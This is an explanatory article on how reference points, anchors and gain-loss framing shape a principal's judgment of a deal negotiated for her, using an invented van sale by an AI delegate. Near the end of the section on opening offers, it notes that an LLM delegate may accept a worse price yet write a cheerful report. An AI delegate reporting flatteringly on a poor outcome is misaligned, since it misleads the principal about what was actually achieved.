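# How reference points and framing change a principal's judgment of a negotiated deal

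## What a principal compares a deal with

In a delegated negotiation, an agent bargains for a principal, as an estate agent does for a homeowner, a union official for a workforce or a software agent for a shopper. The principal has to live with the terms but often sees little of the bargaining and judges the result from a report. To judge whether a price is high or low, the principal has to compare it with another price, and most deals offer several. Psychologists and economists have studied since the 1970s how the choice of comparison changes people's opinion of the same outcome.

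The examples throughout use one invented case. A woman asks an AI system to sell her van, and it sells the van for $9,000. Another buyer had already offered $8,000, and the buyer who got the van first offered $7,500. Similar vans sell for about $9,200. She paid $12,000 for the van some years ago and had hoped to sell it for $10,000.

The woman is the *principal*, the person who has to live with the terms someone else negotiates on her behalf. The AI system is her *delegate*, which negotiates for her and reports the result. Her *verdict* is her overall judgment of whether the deal is acceptable or how good it is, and her *endorsement* is her approval of the deal after she has considered it. She can compare the $9,000 with any of the five other prices. The one she uses is her *reference point*, and it determines whether the $9,000 counts as a gain or a loss.

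Negotiation research has names for some of these prices. The $10,000 is her *target*, the terms she hopes to reach. The $8,000 offer is her *outside option*, what she gets if she makes no deal with this buyer. Roger Fisher and William Ury called the best outside option the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Her *walk-away point*, or reservation price, is the lowest price she would accept. It usually follows from the outside option but need not equal it. If the other buyer seemed likely to back out, she might sensibly accept $7,700 from this one. In this example the other offer is firm, so her walk-away point is also $8,000.

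A *frame* is a way of describing the terms that makes one reference point or aspect prominent. "A thousand dollars more than the other buyer offered" and "a thousand dollars short of your target" are both true of this sale. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) showed that people's preferences can change when only the description of a problem changes. An *anchor* is a number encountered early that shifts later estimates and offers towards it. The $7,500 opening offer could be both an anchor and a reference point, and this overlap causes a good deal of confusion.

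### Terms, choice and judgment

A reference point can affect the terms the delegate negotiates, whether the principal accepts them, and how she judges them afterwards. These effects can conflict. In experiments reported in *Disconnecting Outcomes and Evaluations* (Galinsky and colleagues), negotiators who focused on their target got better prices than those who focused on their BATNA, but were less satisfied with them. *How, when and why do negotiators use reference points?* (Mann, Warsitzka and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, notes that negotiators with high goals claim more value but also end without a deal more often. So the $10,000 target may have helped raise the van's price from $7,500 to $9,000, and then made $9,000 look poor.

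In the van case, the delegate has already sold at $9,000, and only the principal's judgment of the deal is still open. She may have little to base it on. Even people who do the negotiating often get little objective feedback and lack benchmarks for their result, as Novemsky and Schweitzer (2004) observed in *What makes negotiators happy*.

### Scoring the van

The standard account of reference points comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe choices between gambles. Economists had generally assumed that people value the total wealth they end up with. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was psychologically unrealistic for outcomes of ordinary size, which people see as gains or losses relative to a neutral point such as the status quo.

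Prospect theory therefore puts a *value function* on the difference between an outcome x and a reference point r. At the reference point itself the value is zero. Each further dollar of gain adds a little less than the one before, and each further dollar of loss hurts a little less than the one before, so that the step from losing $100 to losing $200 feels larger than the step from losing $1,100 to losing $1,200. The curve is also steeper below the reference point than above it. This is *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices between gambles. With z for the difference x − r, it reads:

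v(z) = z^0.88 for a gain, and v(z) = −2.25 × (−z)^0.88 for a loss.

*Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) extends loss aversion to choices that involve no gamble, such as selling a van for an agreed price. In its model, people compare sure outcomes with a reference state and give a shortfall on any one attribute more weight than an equal improvement.

A cruder version is enough to follow the van. Drop the curvature and let losses count double:

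v = x − r for a gain, and v = 2(x − r) for a loss.

The deal's score is then the dollars above the walk-away point plus v. The first part is $9,000 − $8,000 = $1,000. Changing what the principal compares the price with changes only v.

| Reference point | r | x − r | v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's opening offer | $7,500 | +1,500 | +1,500 | +2,500 |
| Walk-away point | $8,000 | +1,000 | +1,000 | +2,000 |
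| Market price of similar vans | $9,200 | −200 | −400 | +600 |
| Target | $10,000 | −1,000 | −2,000 | −1,000 |
| Price she once paid | $12,000 | −3,000 | −6,000 | −5,000 |

If the principal approves any deal that scores above zero, she will approve the same $9,000 sale when she compares it with the opening offer, the walk-away point or the market price, but reject it when she compares it with her target or the price she paid.

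The scores are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The factor of 2 for loss aversion is a round number close to the "2 to 2.5" that Chicago Booth's *Business 38913* (2015), a set of course notes on judgment and decision making, gives for two classic papers, but Mellers, Yin and Berman (2021) report conditions in which gains outweigh losses. With no loss aversion, the five scores would be 2,500, 2,000, 800, 0 and −2,000, which keeps the same order and more than half of the original spread. The target's score, however, is negative only because of loss aversion. The market price would produce a negative score only if losses counted more than five times as much as gains.

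Leaving out the curvature somewhat exaggerates the bottom row. Under the 1992 formula, a shortfall of $3,000 hurts about 2.6 times as much as one of $1,000, compared with three times as much in the simplified form. The row for the walk-away point counts the same $1,000 twice, once as money and once as a felt gain.

That double entry is deliberate. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2004) uses the same two parts: "consumption utility", which depends on what a person actually gets, and "gain-loss utility", which depends on how that compares with a reference point. How much gain-loss utility should count towards the principal's real interest is a separate question. A later section gives it a weight π between 0 and 1, while the table counts it in full. Köszegi and Rabin use a person's recent expectations as the reference point, which would add a sixth candidate in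 the van case, and one that can change. The sale would bring no gain or loss if the delegate had written the day before that $9,000 looked likely, but it would bring a disappointment if the delegate had written that $9,500 looked likely.

A principal may accept a deal even if its score is negative. Suppose the delegate asks her before it sells, and the only alternative is the other buyer's $8,000. Against her target, $9,000 scores −1,000 and $8,000 scores −4,000, so if she scores both, she takes the $9,000, unhappily. She would make the same choice with any reference point in the table, because with r fixed the score always rises with the price. The reference point can change her choice if she looks at the deal alone and asks only whether it is good enough. It can also change her choice if the alternative is a gamble, such as relisting the van and waiting for a better buyer, because the curvature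 and the extra weight on losses then both affect the scores. So evidence that a comparison makes people less satisfied does not show that it makes them turn down good deals.

### Several reference points at once

In early work on prospect theory, researchers could mostly assume a single neutral reference point, usually the status quo. Kahneman returned to this assumption in a 1992 essay on negotiation, *Reference points, anchors, norms, and mixed feelings*. A negotiator has several reasonable reference points: the present state of affairs, an earlier contract, a hope, and the sum that other people normally get. An outcome can beat one of them and fall short of another, which explains the mixed feelings in the title. A principal whose van sells for $9,000 can be pleased that it went for more than another buyer offered and also disappointed that it went for less than she had hoped.

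Practitioners describe much the same variety. Mann and colleagues asked 58 experienced German negotiators from business, collective bargaining and politics about their successes and failures, and sorted the answers into 14 types of reference point. Most experiments use only goals, limits or BATNAs. One mayor counted a negotiation as a success because the result was better than the other side's offer, which is the comparison in the top row of the van table. A head of procurement compared a new supplier's price with the existing supplier's. People who negotiated for others also used reference points that came from those they represented. A purchasing manager had orders to cut material prices by at least three per cent, and a retail manager kept in mind the lowest margin that the merchants he represented would accept.

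The interviewees often changed their reference point during a negotiation, and some used one afterwards to justify the outcome to their own organisation, which is close to what a delegate does in its report. Interviews of this kind can show which comparisons negotiators mention, but not that a comparison caused their satisfaction. The mayor may have been pleased for other reasons and cited the opening offer to explain it.

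Experiments by Kahneman and Grant suggest that people with several standards available tend to pick one rather than blend them. Kahneman (1991), a report on research for the US Air Force, describes how 77 students read about three people's results in activities such as sports, sales or a maths quiz. The three people's ranges did not overlap, so a new result could be bad by one person's own record and good by the standard of the group. In one case, on a seven-point scale centred on zero, the same result got an average rating of −1.86 from students told to use the person's own record and +1.73 from students told to use the group. Most students without instructions did not give ratings in between. Their ratings scattered widely, as they would if each student had chosen one standard, and the researchers estimated that about 81 per cent chose the person's own record.

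A second experiment changed only the warm-up task. In the first, students began by finding each person's middle score. In the second, 69 new students ranked all nine earlier scores together, and the estimated share who judged by the person's own record fell to 48 per cent. In a few cases, the ratings fitted a blend of the two standards better than a choice between them. The sorting task was enough to shift the judgments, though nobody had argued for either standard. The students were rating strangers' results with nothing at stake, and a principal who has just sold her own van may hold on to her favourite comparison more firmly. Still, the finding fits Neale and Bazerman's remark in *Negotiating rationally* (1992) that the choice of a referent is rarely objective and yet changes how attractive an outcome looks.

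When people use more than one reference point, their judgment depends on how they combine them. They might compare the outcome with the average of the reference points, or compare it with each one separately and add up the feelings. In *Multiple reference points in satisfaction and fairness assessment*, Ordóñez, Connolly and Coughlan had people rate satisfaction and fairness with two reference points present. According to Chicago Booth's notes, the results support separate comparisons. If so, the emotional part of the judgment is a weighted sum, w₁v(x − r₁) + w₂v(x − r₂) + …, where v(x − r) is the feeling from comparing outcome x with reference point r, and w is the attention that reference point gets.

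For the van, the two methods give scores with opposite signs. The five reference points average $9,340, so $9,000 falls $340 short, v is −680 and the score is +320. Comparing $9,000 with each point separately, at a weight of one fifth each, gives a felt part of −1,180 and a score of −180. Separate comparisons give a lower score because each shortfall counts double before any gain can offset it. Equal weights are a convenience, and whoever decides which comparison the principal thinks about longest is in effect setting the weights.

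Price is only one attribute of most deals. A sales manager in the food industry told Mann and colleagues that the price in a renewed agreement was acceptable but the volume was a real loss compared with the old agreement. Kahneman reports a small study with O'Curry and Lovallo in which 18 business students who regularly bought beer imagined a 30 per cent price cut. Sixteen chose a better beer, and average spending rose only from 4.16 to 4.20. The students seem to have had a reference level for spending as well as one for quality. A fuller account of the van would have to include the date of payment, the paperwork and the nuisance of strangers coming for test drives, each with its own reference point.

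### Anchors and reference points

Kahneman's 1992 essay also distinguishes reference points from anchors, which are easy to confuse because the same number can be both. A reference point changes how the principal feels about a known amount, such as $9,000, while an anchor changes her judgment of a fact or her choice of a number. In the 1991 report, Kahneman describes anchoring as a kind of contamination. A person considers the anchor as a possible answer to a question, and her eventual answer is a compromise between the anchor and what she would otherwise have said, even when the anchor is uninformative.

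The buyer's opening offer of $7,500 can act as a reference point or an anchor. If it acts as a reference point, she still thinks similar vans sell for $9,200, but she is pleased because $9,000 is $1,500 more than the buyer first offered. If it acts as an anchor, it changes what she thinks similar vans sell for. She might lower her estimate to $8,800, and if she then compares the sale with that estimate, a loss of $200 becomes a gain of $200 and the score rises from 600 to 1,200. She is happier with the deal in both cases, so a researcher who asks only about her satisfaction can't distinguish them and would also have to ask what she thinks the van was worth.

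Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a choice reflects how people value an outcome or what they expect to happen. Heath, Huddart and Lang found in 1999 that employees were twice as likely to exercise stock options once the share price passed its high for the past 12 months. The old high may have been a reference point, so that selling above it felt like a gain. But employees may equally have expected the price to fall back. Chicago Booth's notes use the case to illustrate this difficulty.

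Anchors and reference points also tend to affect judgments in different ways. Anchoring produces *assimilation*, where a judgment or offer moves towards the comparison value. Comparison with a reference point typically produces *contrast*, where an outcome seems better beside a poor value and worse beside a good one. In *Comparisons*, Graeber and Enke (2026) propose a rule for when each occurs. They suggest that people who are unsure how to turn the facts of a decision into an answer use comparison values as information, and that the direction of the effect depends on what the value resembles. For example, if someone deciding how long to work sees a high typical hourly wage, her own wage looks poor and she works less. If she sees a high figure for typical daily earnings, it suggests a sum to aim for and she works more.

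Applied to the van, the rule would treat the offered price as a fact that the principal reacts to, so a high price elsewhere would make her less willing to accept it. A counteroffer is a number that she or her delegate has to produce, so a high price elsewhere would raise it and a low opening offer would lower it. The buyer's $7,500 could therefore have first anchored the delegate's counteroffers, lowering the final price, and then served as the principal's reference point, making that lower price look to her like a $1,500 gain.

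## Opening offers and list prices as anchors

An opening offer can pull the final price toward it (assimilation) and change how good that price looks afterwards by comparison (contrast). Researchers have often tested the effect on prices, but seldom whether the opening offer changes people's opinion of a price that is held constant. Many of their results on satisfaction come from people who also got worse terms.

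### How an anchor moves an estimate

Estimates move towards a number even when people can see that it is random. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it stopped at, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median answer was 45 per cent when the wheel stopped at 65 and 25 per cent when it stopped at 10, according to Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* (1993). The answers differed by 20 points and the anchors by 55, a ratio of about 36 per cent, which researchers call the anchoring index.

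One explanation is *insufficient adjustment*. A person starts at the anchor, moves away from it in steps, and stops at the first number that seems plausible, because going further takes effort. Suppose the van's owner would find any value between $8,800 and $9,600 believable. She would stop at about $8,800 if she started from $7,500, and at about $9,600 if she started from $11,000. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar pattern when students had to estimate a product quickly. The median guess was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but only 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. Students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted from there, and both groups stopped far short of the correct answer, 40,320.

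In the 1990s, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed *selective accessibility*, the idea that an anchor affects judgment by changing which facts come to mind. When the owner considers whether the van might be worth $7,500, she looks for facts that support that figure, such as the mileage and the dent in the door. Those facts are then easier to recall than the new tyres, and she relies on them when she estimates the value herself. An anchor of $11,000 would have made her think of the tyres first.

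The evidence does not clearly favour either explanation. If people stopped adjusting too early, rewarding accuracy should make them adjust further, but Plous reports that the effect persists despite such rewards. The other explanation, that an anchor brings to mind facts that support it, does not easily account for absurd anchors, which work as well as plausible ones. People gave higher estimates of the average price of a college textbook after considering whether it was more or less than $7,128.53, and it is hard to imagine what facts supporting that price could have come to mind.

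An offer also differs from a number on a wheel because somebody chose it. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025) point out in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* that an ambitious offer can suggest that the person making it has good alternatives and does not need the deal. A recipient who believes this may make a more generous counteroffer, which is not a mistake if the belief is correct.

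### Estate agents and the list price

A list price is an opening offer to every possible buyer. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) tested whether it affects professionals, in an experiment that Plous describes. Dozens of estate agents each had twenty minutes to tour one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona. Each agent also had a ten-page packet with the usual information, including recent sales nearby and the prices of other houses on the market. The packets for each house differed only in its list price, which was about 4 per cent or 11 to 12 per cent above or below the official appraisal. For the house appraised at $135,000, the agents' average estimates were as follows.

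| Agents' estimate | List price $119,900 | List price $129,900 | List price $139,900 | List price $149,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraised value | $114,204 | $126,772 | $125,041 | $128,754 |
| Recommended selling price | $117,745 | $127,836 | $128,530 | $130,981 |
| Reasonable purchase price | $111,454 | $123,209 | $124,653 | $127,318 |
| Lowest acceptable offer | $111,136 | $122,254 | $121,884 | $123,818 |

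The average appraisal was $14,550 higher at the highest list price than at the lowest, which was $30,000 less, giving an anchoring index of about 49 per cent. Most of the rise came between the two lowest list prices, and the average appraisal fell slightly at the next price up. The study included only dozens of agents, so this uneven pattern may be noise. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later test, reports a larger index of 67 per cent for professional agents.

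Only about one agent in ten named the list price among their top three considerations. Some may have been embarrassed to admit using it, but Plous thinks many did not know it had influenced them. If so, asking a principal what she based her judgment on will not reliably reveal whether an anchor affected it.

The agents may have been reasonable to give the list price some weight, since owners usually have reasons for the price they ask. But half the difference seems a lot for people who had just walked through the house with a list of comparable sales. The effect on what buyers pay seems to be much weaker. In actual US home sales, overpricing an average home by 10 to 20 per cent was associated with an increase of only $117 to $163 in its sale price. A buyer who can visit the house next door has less reason to rely on an inflated price than an agent who has to write down an estimate.

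### Ambitious first offers

Petrowsky and colleagues combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with positive values favouring the person who makes the offer. Ambitious first offers led to much better terms for that person than moderate ones (g = 1.14), but also to fewer deals (g = −0.42) and lower *subjective value* among recipients (g = −0.40), which covers negotiators' feelings about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship. By the researchers' conversion, 75 in 100 negotiators would get better terms by opening ambitiously, and 60 in 100 would face a higher risk of no deal.

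The effect of 1.14 depends partly on how far apart the experimenters set the two offers. The predicted effect of opening at $1,100 instead of $1,000 is only about 0.45. Journals also seem to have published positive results more readily than null ones. Two methods of correcting for this reduce the 1.14 to 0.32 and 0.56, and the 0.56 is no longer reliably different from zero. The corrections hardly change the effects on deals and subjective value, though the effect on deals rests on only seven studies.

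The average effect of −0.40 does not show that ambitious offers make people like their outcomes less. Such a finding would contradict contrast, which predicts that a recipient who starts from a terrible offer should be pleased with whatever she gets beyond it. In studies where people bargained to an agreement, recipients of ambitious offers usually got worse terms, which is reason enough to be less happy. Many of the 41 effects behind the average also concern the other negotiator rather than the deal. Fifteen measure how much recipients liked the person who made the offer, would hire that person, or saw the person as benevolent or manipulative. Only two are labeled "outcome". Both are slightly positive, but they come from a single sample of 112 Canadians, which is too little evidence to show that ambitious offers make people like their outcomes more.

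The same paper reports two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. In one, 1,052 Americans played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Right after seeing the offer, buyers estimated the risk of ending without a deal and answered four questions about the relationship, such as whether the offer laid a good foundation for future dealings. They then sent up to four counteroffers to a programmed seller that never lowered the price. The other experiment worked the same way, but its 1,069 participants negotiated several issues in the sale of a café.

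In both experiments, higher opening offers led to higher counteroffers, a higher expected risk of failure and worse ratings of the relationship. For the plant, the size of the opening offer explained about a third of the variation in final counteroffers and about a quarter of the variation in relationship ratings. The effect on price was weaker in the more complex negotiation, with a standardised slope for final counteroffers of 0.38 for the café and 0.50 for the plant. The slope for relationship ratings was nearly the same, at −0.39 for the café and −0.43 for the plant. An opening offer should therefore influence the terms most in a simple negotiation, such as a van sale where only the price is at issue.

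Of the explanations that the researchers measured, anger best predicted the relationship ratings. It accounted for 40 per cent of the explained variation in those ratings in the plant experiment and 52 per cent in the café experiment, but for no more than 3 per cent of the explained variation in counteroffers in either. The opening price could still influence buyers who were very angry with the seller. However, buyers answered the questions about anger only at the end, so the experiments cannot establish that the anger came before the poor ratings. The set-up also gave buyers good reason to be angry, because three of the four opening prices for the plant were above the most they could pay and the seller refused to change the price.

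Buyers' answers about anchoring fit neither explanation well. After higher opening offers, buyers reported thinking less about the plant's advantages and were more inclined to feel they had moved far enough from the seller's number. Petrowsky and colleagues suggest that people may not notice when they adjust too little. A buyer who counters a $36 million offer with $24 million has moved a long way, even if $24 million is still too much. Anger may also have kept buyers from thinking about the plant's advantages.

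Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach (2014), in *Winning a battle but losing the war*, studied people's reactions in negotiations that continued to an agreed price. Their 176 Israeli students negotiated face to face over a similar plant, and the researchers told about a third of the buyers to open with a low offer. These buyers paid an average of 19.9 million shekels, compared with about 21.5 million in the other two groups. Their sellers were less willing to deal with them again, averaging 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.2.

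A further analysis found that the tactic had no effect on the sellers' attitudes beyond its effect through the price and how well they thought they had done. The sellers minded the worse price, but they showed no additional resentment at the low opening offer or pleasure at having got the buyer to raise it, though these two reactions may have cancelled each other out. This analysis comes closer to testing contrast than the meta-analysis does, and it found no support for it.

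### Simulated buyers who pay more

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result when language models bargained with each other. The researchers drew 161 items from a dataset of online bargaining and ran each negotiation twice with randomly assigned personalities, which gave 322 simulations per condition. In the baseline condition, neither model had special instructions. In the anchoring condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price. Afterwards, both models completed a 16-question satisfaction survey designed for human negotiators.

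With all four standard models (GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), buyers paid more when the seller opened high. The researchers scored a price as 1 if it matched the buyer's target and 0 if it matched the highest acceptable price. They calculated this limit for scoring and did not show it to the models. When the seller opened high, GPT-4o's average score as a buyer fell from −0.04 to −0.41, which corresponds to a price well above the limit. In 32 of 50 selected cases, the GPT-4o buyer reported higher satisfaction after the high opening offer than in the baseline, despite paying more.

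Across all the simulations, GPT-4o's average satisfaction with the outcome rose only from 4.96 to 5.00 on a seven-point scale, and its average satisfaction with the process from 5.30 to 5.42. For GPT-4 and Qwen2.5, average satisfaction with the outcome fell slightly. The 50 cases were only a selection, and a fair coin would land heads at least 32 times in 50 tosses about 3 per cent of the time. The safer conclusion is that the simulated buyers paid considerably more while their satisfaction scores hardly changed.

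Takenami and colleagues also tested two models that reason at length before answering. QwQ, which its developers built on Qwen2.5, lost 0.26 points of buyer score to the high opening offer, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5. When the researchers warned it about the seller's tactic, it lost nothing on average. OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o without a warning (0.40 against 0.38), but lost less with one (0.20 against 0.32). Most of these models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the numbers may not apply to a delegate in use today. QwQ's results give some reason to expect newer reasoning models to resist anchors better, but they do not show whether such a model would recognise a poor price when rating its own satisfaction.

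Timing may explain part of the disagreement with the human experiments. Both teams took questions about the relationship from the same survey, but Petrowsky and colleagues asked them before the seller could concede, while Takenami and colleagues asked them after the bargaining ended. A person angered by a $36 million opening offer might feel better once the seller has come down to $24 million.

Takenami and colleagues offer a similar explanation: the buyer takes the reduction from a high opening price as a success. Their main example, a negotiation over an apartment, fits this explanation poorly. The baseline seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150, a $400 reduction. The anchoring seller opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450, a $300 reduction. The second buyer paid more and won a smaller concession, but still appeared more satisfied with the process and the relationship. Something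 other than the size of the concession must have affected the buyer's answers, perhaps the friendliness of the conversation.

It is also unclear whether the models' answers measure feelings. A language model that plays a buyer loses no money, and it has learned from human writing how people talk after haggling successfully. It can express satisfaction without anything like the anger that predicted the human ratings, so the simulations are better evidence of what a model may write after a negotiation than of what a human buyer would feel.

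Studies of people suggest that concessions affect satisfaction. In a scenario study, *Unilateral concessions from the other party*, Kwon and Weingart (2004) varied whether the other side conceded immediately, gradually or late. The timing changed both how people valued the object and how satisfied they were with the other negotiator. In *Acknowledging The Other Side In Negotiation* (2008), students who favoured legalising marijuana bargained with a member of the research team who posed as an opponent. When the opponent credited a student with influencing a concession, the student thought the concession was larger and was more likely to accept it.

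Negotiators are less satisfied when the other side accepts their first offer at once than when they have to haggle, even if the quick deal is as good or better. In one experimental scenario, a shopper offers a price for an oriental rug, and the shopkeeper either agrees immediately or bargains before they settle on the same price. Immediate agreement makes people think they could have done better. They may well be right, since a quick yes suggests that the shopkeeper would have taken less. As with the target-focused negotiators whom Galinsky and colleagues studied, the less satisfied person may have the better deal.

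### Reading about the opening offer afterwards

The principal in the van case learns only from a report that the buyer opened at $7,500 and paid $9,000. She had no chance to enjoy talking the buyer up, and she probably feels less anger than the human buyers in the experiments, though a report could provoke some by describing the offer as an insult. The opening offer can still change what she thinks similar vans sell for and make $9,000 look good by comparison. None of these experiments tested someone who learned of the opening offer only after the deal.

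If she does judge the price against the opening offer, she may prefer a worse deal. Let p be the final price and o the opening offer, and suppose p falls by b dollars for every dollar the buyer lowers o. The simplified scoring used earlier for the van gives her a score of (p − 8,000) + (p − o). When the buyer opens one dollar lower, p falls by b and o falls by 1, so her score changes by 1 − 2b. If b is less than one half, a lower opening offer raises her score even though she receives less money.

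In the experiment by Maaravi and colleagues, first offers averaged about 7.4 million shekels lower when the buyer used the anchoring tactic than when the buyer used a neutral one, and final prices were about 1.6 million lower, so b is near 0.2. This estimate is rough because sellers usually made the first offer in the neutral group. If b is 0.2 for the van, a buyer who opened at $6,500 instead of $7,500 would pay $8,800 instead of $9,000. The principal would receive $200 less, but her score would rise from 2,500 to 3,100.

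The sellers in that experiment did not seem to judge their deals this way. But they also had a valuation of the plant and the price of a similar one for comparison, and a principal may have neither if the delegate's report mentions only the opening offer. A delegate that runs on a language model could make this worse if it resembles the simulated buyers, because it may accept a poorer price and still write a cheerful account of the negotiation.

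Plous suggests countering an extreme anchor by imagining one that is equally extreme in the other direction. The van's owner could ask herself how she would feel about $9,000 if the buyer had opened at $8,900. Her gain over the opening offer would shrink from $1,500 to $100, though she would receive the same amount.

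## Describing the same terms as a gain or a loss

A report can make $9,000 look better or worse without comparing it with a new number. The van's price is 90 per cent of the owner's $10,000 target, and also 10 per cent short of it. Psychologists call the first description a gain frame, because it draws attention to what she got, and the second a loss frame, because it draws attention to what she missed. They have tested these frames in choices that involve risk, in descriptions of a single quality, and in the concessions people make while bargaining. The mechanisms seem to differ across these settings, so a result from one may not apply to a report on a finished deal.

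### Risky choices, attributes and concessions

*Risky-choice framing* applies when someone chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble. Neale and Bazerman describe a car company executive who may have to close three plants and cut 6,000 jobs. One plan would certainly save one plant and 2,000 jobs. The other has a one-third chance of saving all the plants and jobs and a two-thirds chance of saving none. About 76 per cent of managers chose the certain plan when it was worded this way, but only about 22 per cent chose it when it was worded as losing two plants and 4,000 jobs.

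Prospect theory explains the switch by the curvature of its value function. Suppose the van's owner could still turn down the $9,000 and relist the van, with an even chance of selling it for $10,000 and otherwise accepting the other buyer's $8,000. If she measures from $8,000, she is choosing between a certain gain of $1,000 and an even chance of gaining $2,000. The larger gain feels less than twice as good as the smaller one, so she sells. If she measures from $10,000, she is choosing between a certain loss of $1,000 and an even chance of losing $2,000. The larger loss hurts less than twice as much as the smaller one, so she relists.

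Under the 1992 formula, relisting scores 0.5 × 2,000^0.88 ÷ 1,000^0.88, or about 0.92, times what the sale scores. The ratio is the same in both frames because the loss frame multiplies both options by 2.25, which cancels out. The managers' switch is therefore evidence for curvature but little evidence for or against loss aversion. Curvature alone also has a fairly weak effect, and would change the owner's decision only if her chance of finding a $10,000 buyer were between about 46 and 54 per cent. In the full 1992 theory, people also give middling probabilities too little weight, which widens the range to roughly 36 to 71 per cent.

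*Attribute framing* describes one quality of a thing in positive or negative terms, with no gamble involved. Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth reported in 1988 that people rated minced beef more favourably when the label called it 75 per cent lean than when it called it 25 per cent fat. The difference shrank once people had tasted the beef. A possible explanation, similar to selective accessibility, is that the word "lean" brings good qualities to mind and people then rely on them. The van's owner is in a harder position than the tasters, because having $9,000 in the bank does not tell her whether the van should have sold for more.

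*Concession framing* means describing a move in bargaining as something given up or something obtained. Neale and Bazerman give the example of workers who earn $15 an hour and have demanded $19. An offer of $17 is $2 more than they earn and $2 less than they asked for. Loss aversion makes their judgment of the offer depend on which figure they compare it with. If losses count twice as much as gains, settling for $17 instead of $18 feels twice as bad when they see it as a larger loss from their demand as when they see it as a smaller gain over their present wage.

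Once the van is sold, the owner has no risky choice left to make, so risky-choice framing can't change her decision. It could if the delegate asked for her approval before selling and described the sale as a sure gain over the other offer. Attribute framing works as well after a deal as before it. The delegate's report can also frame past concessions, for example by giving the sum the buyer added to the opening offer or the sum the delegate took off the asking price. But most experiments on concession framing measure what people do while they bargain, so they apply only indirectly to a report on a finished deal.

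### Frames during the bargaining

In an experiment Neale and Bazerman published in 1985, participants played negotiators for management or labour and bargained over five issues. The researchers told half of them that any concession from their initial offer was a loss to the people they represented, and told the rest that any agreement better than the current contract was a gain to those people. Negotiators given the loss instruction conceded less and reached fewer agreements, while those given the gain instruction judged the outcomes to be fairer.

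The fairness ratings are the closest measure of how a principal would judge a deal, but the two groups rated different terms. Because they had bargained differently, the gain group's agreements may really have been more balanced. The instructions also differed in more than wording. One group compared its results with an opening position and the other with an existing contract, and a negotiator told that every concession hurts the membership may take that as an order not to concede. The participants also acted as delegates, and nobody asked the workers or shareholders they represented for an opinion.

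Other research on the two frames came closer to changing only the wording. Neale and Bazerman describe a refrigerator wholesaler negotiating an $8,000 sale with a buyer who wants $2,000 towards shipping, financing and similar expenses. The wholesaler can try to increase the $6,000 net profit or reduce the $2,000 in expenses, which amounts to the same thing. In a market simulation built on this equivalence, negotiators who thought about profit conceded more and completed more deals than those who thought about expenses. The profit group earned more in total, but less per deal on average.

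The better frame for a delegate therefore depends on its task. A wholesaler with a warehouse of refrigerators gains from closing more deals. Someone selling one van, with a firm outside offer of $8,000, can use a delegate that concedes slowly, because if the negotiation fails, she loses at most the difference between that offer and the price she might have got.

A good mood can also reverse the effect of a loss frame. In a later simulation, participants negotiated three issues with a programmed opponent. A loss frame reduced concessions among participants in an ordinary mood, as in the earlier work, but increased them among participants in a good mood. People in a good mood may use a different reference point from the one the experimenter's frame implies.

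An opponent's language can also change how a negotiator frames a deal. De Dreu, Emans and van de Vliert (1992), in *The Influence of Own Cognitive and Other's Communicated Gain or Loss Frame*, gave negotiators a gain or loss frame and paired them with an opponent who spoke of gains, spoke of losses, or gave no indication of either. Negotiators with a gain frame adopted a loss frame when their opponent spoke of losses. Those who started with a loss frame were not significantly influenced by either kind of talk, perhaps because they were concentrating on their own results.

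In a second experiment, with 107 undergraduates, de Dreu, Carnevale and colleagues (1994, *Effects of gain-loss frames in negotiation*) also varied what negotiators knew beforehand about the opponent's frame. Participants saw an opponent with a loss frame as more cooperative, yet they demanded more from that opponent and conceded less. Loss aversion may explain this. A concession seems more generous if the other side has to take a loss to make it, and people may push harder against someone they expect to be generous. Participants also demanded less and conceded more when the opponent spoke of gains rather than losses, again mainly if they had a gain frame themselves.

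In both results, an opponent's loss frame makes a negotiator tougher, but for different reasons. A researcher could not tell from the size of the demands alone whether the negotiator had adopted the opponent's frame or was taking advantage of it.

If principals adopt a delegate's frame in the same lopsided way, a gloomy report could make an owner unhappy with a sale she had been content with, while a cheerful one would do little for an owner already thinking about her missing $1,000. The comparison is loose, though, because a negotiator has good reason to distrust an opponent who talks about how much everyone is gaining. The owner chose her delegate to act for her, so she may accept a cheerful description from it that she would reject from the buyer.

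### Settling a claim or going to trial

A claimant in a legal dispute can usually choose between a certain settlement and going to court, where they risk getting less. Korobkin and Guthrie (1994), in *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement*, report nine laboratory experiments on this choice with nearly 450 participants. Some varied whether the same settlement appeared as a gain or a loss. Others tested the desire for equity and *reactive devaluation*, the tendency to think less of an offer because the other side made it. Overall, the results supported the hypothesis that people do not simply choose the option with the higher expected value.

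In a hypothetical claim, an insurer offers a driver $20,000 for her wrecked car, and a trial would bring her $24,000 or $16,000 with equal probability. Prospect theory predicts that her choice will depend on what the car was worth, even though the offer and the odds stay the same. If it was worth $15,000, every outcome is a gain, and the theory predicts that she will settle. If it was worth $25,000, every outcome is a loss, and the theory predicts that she will go to trial.

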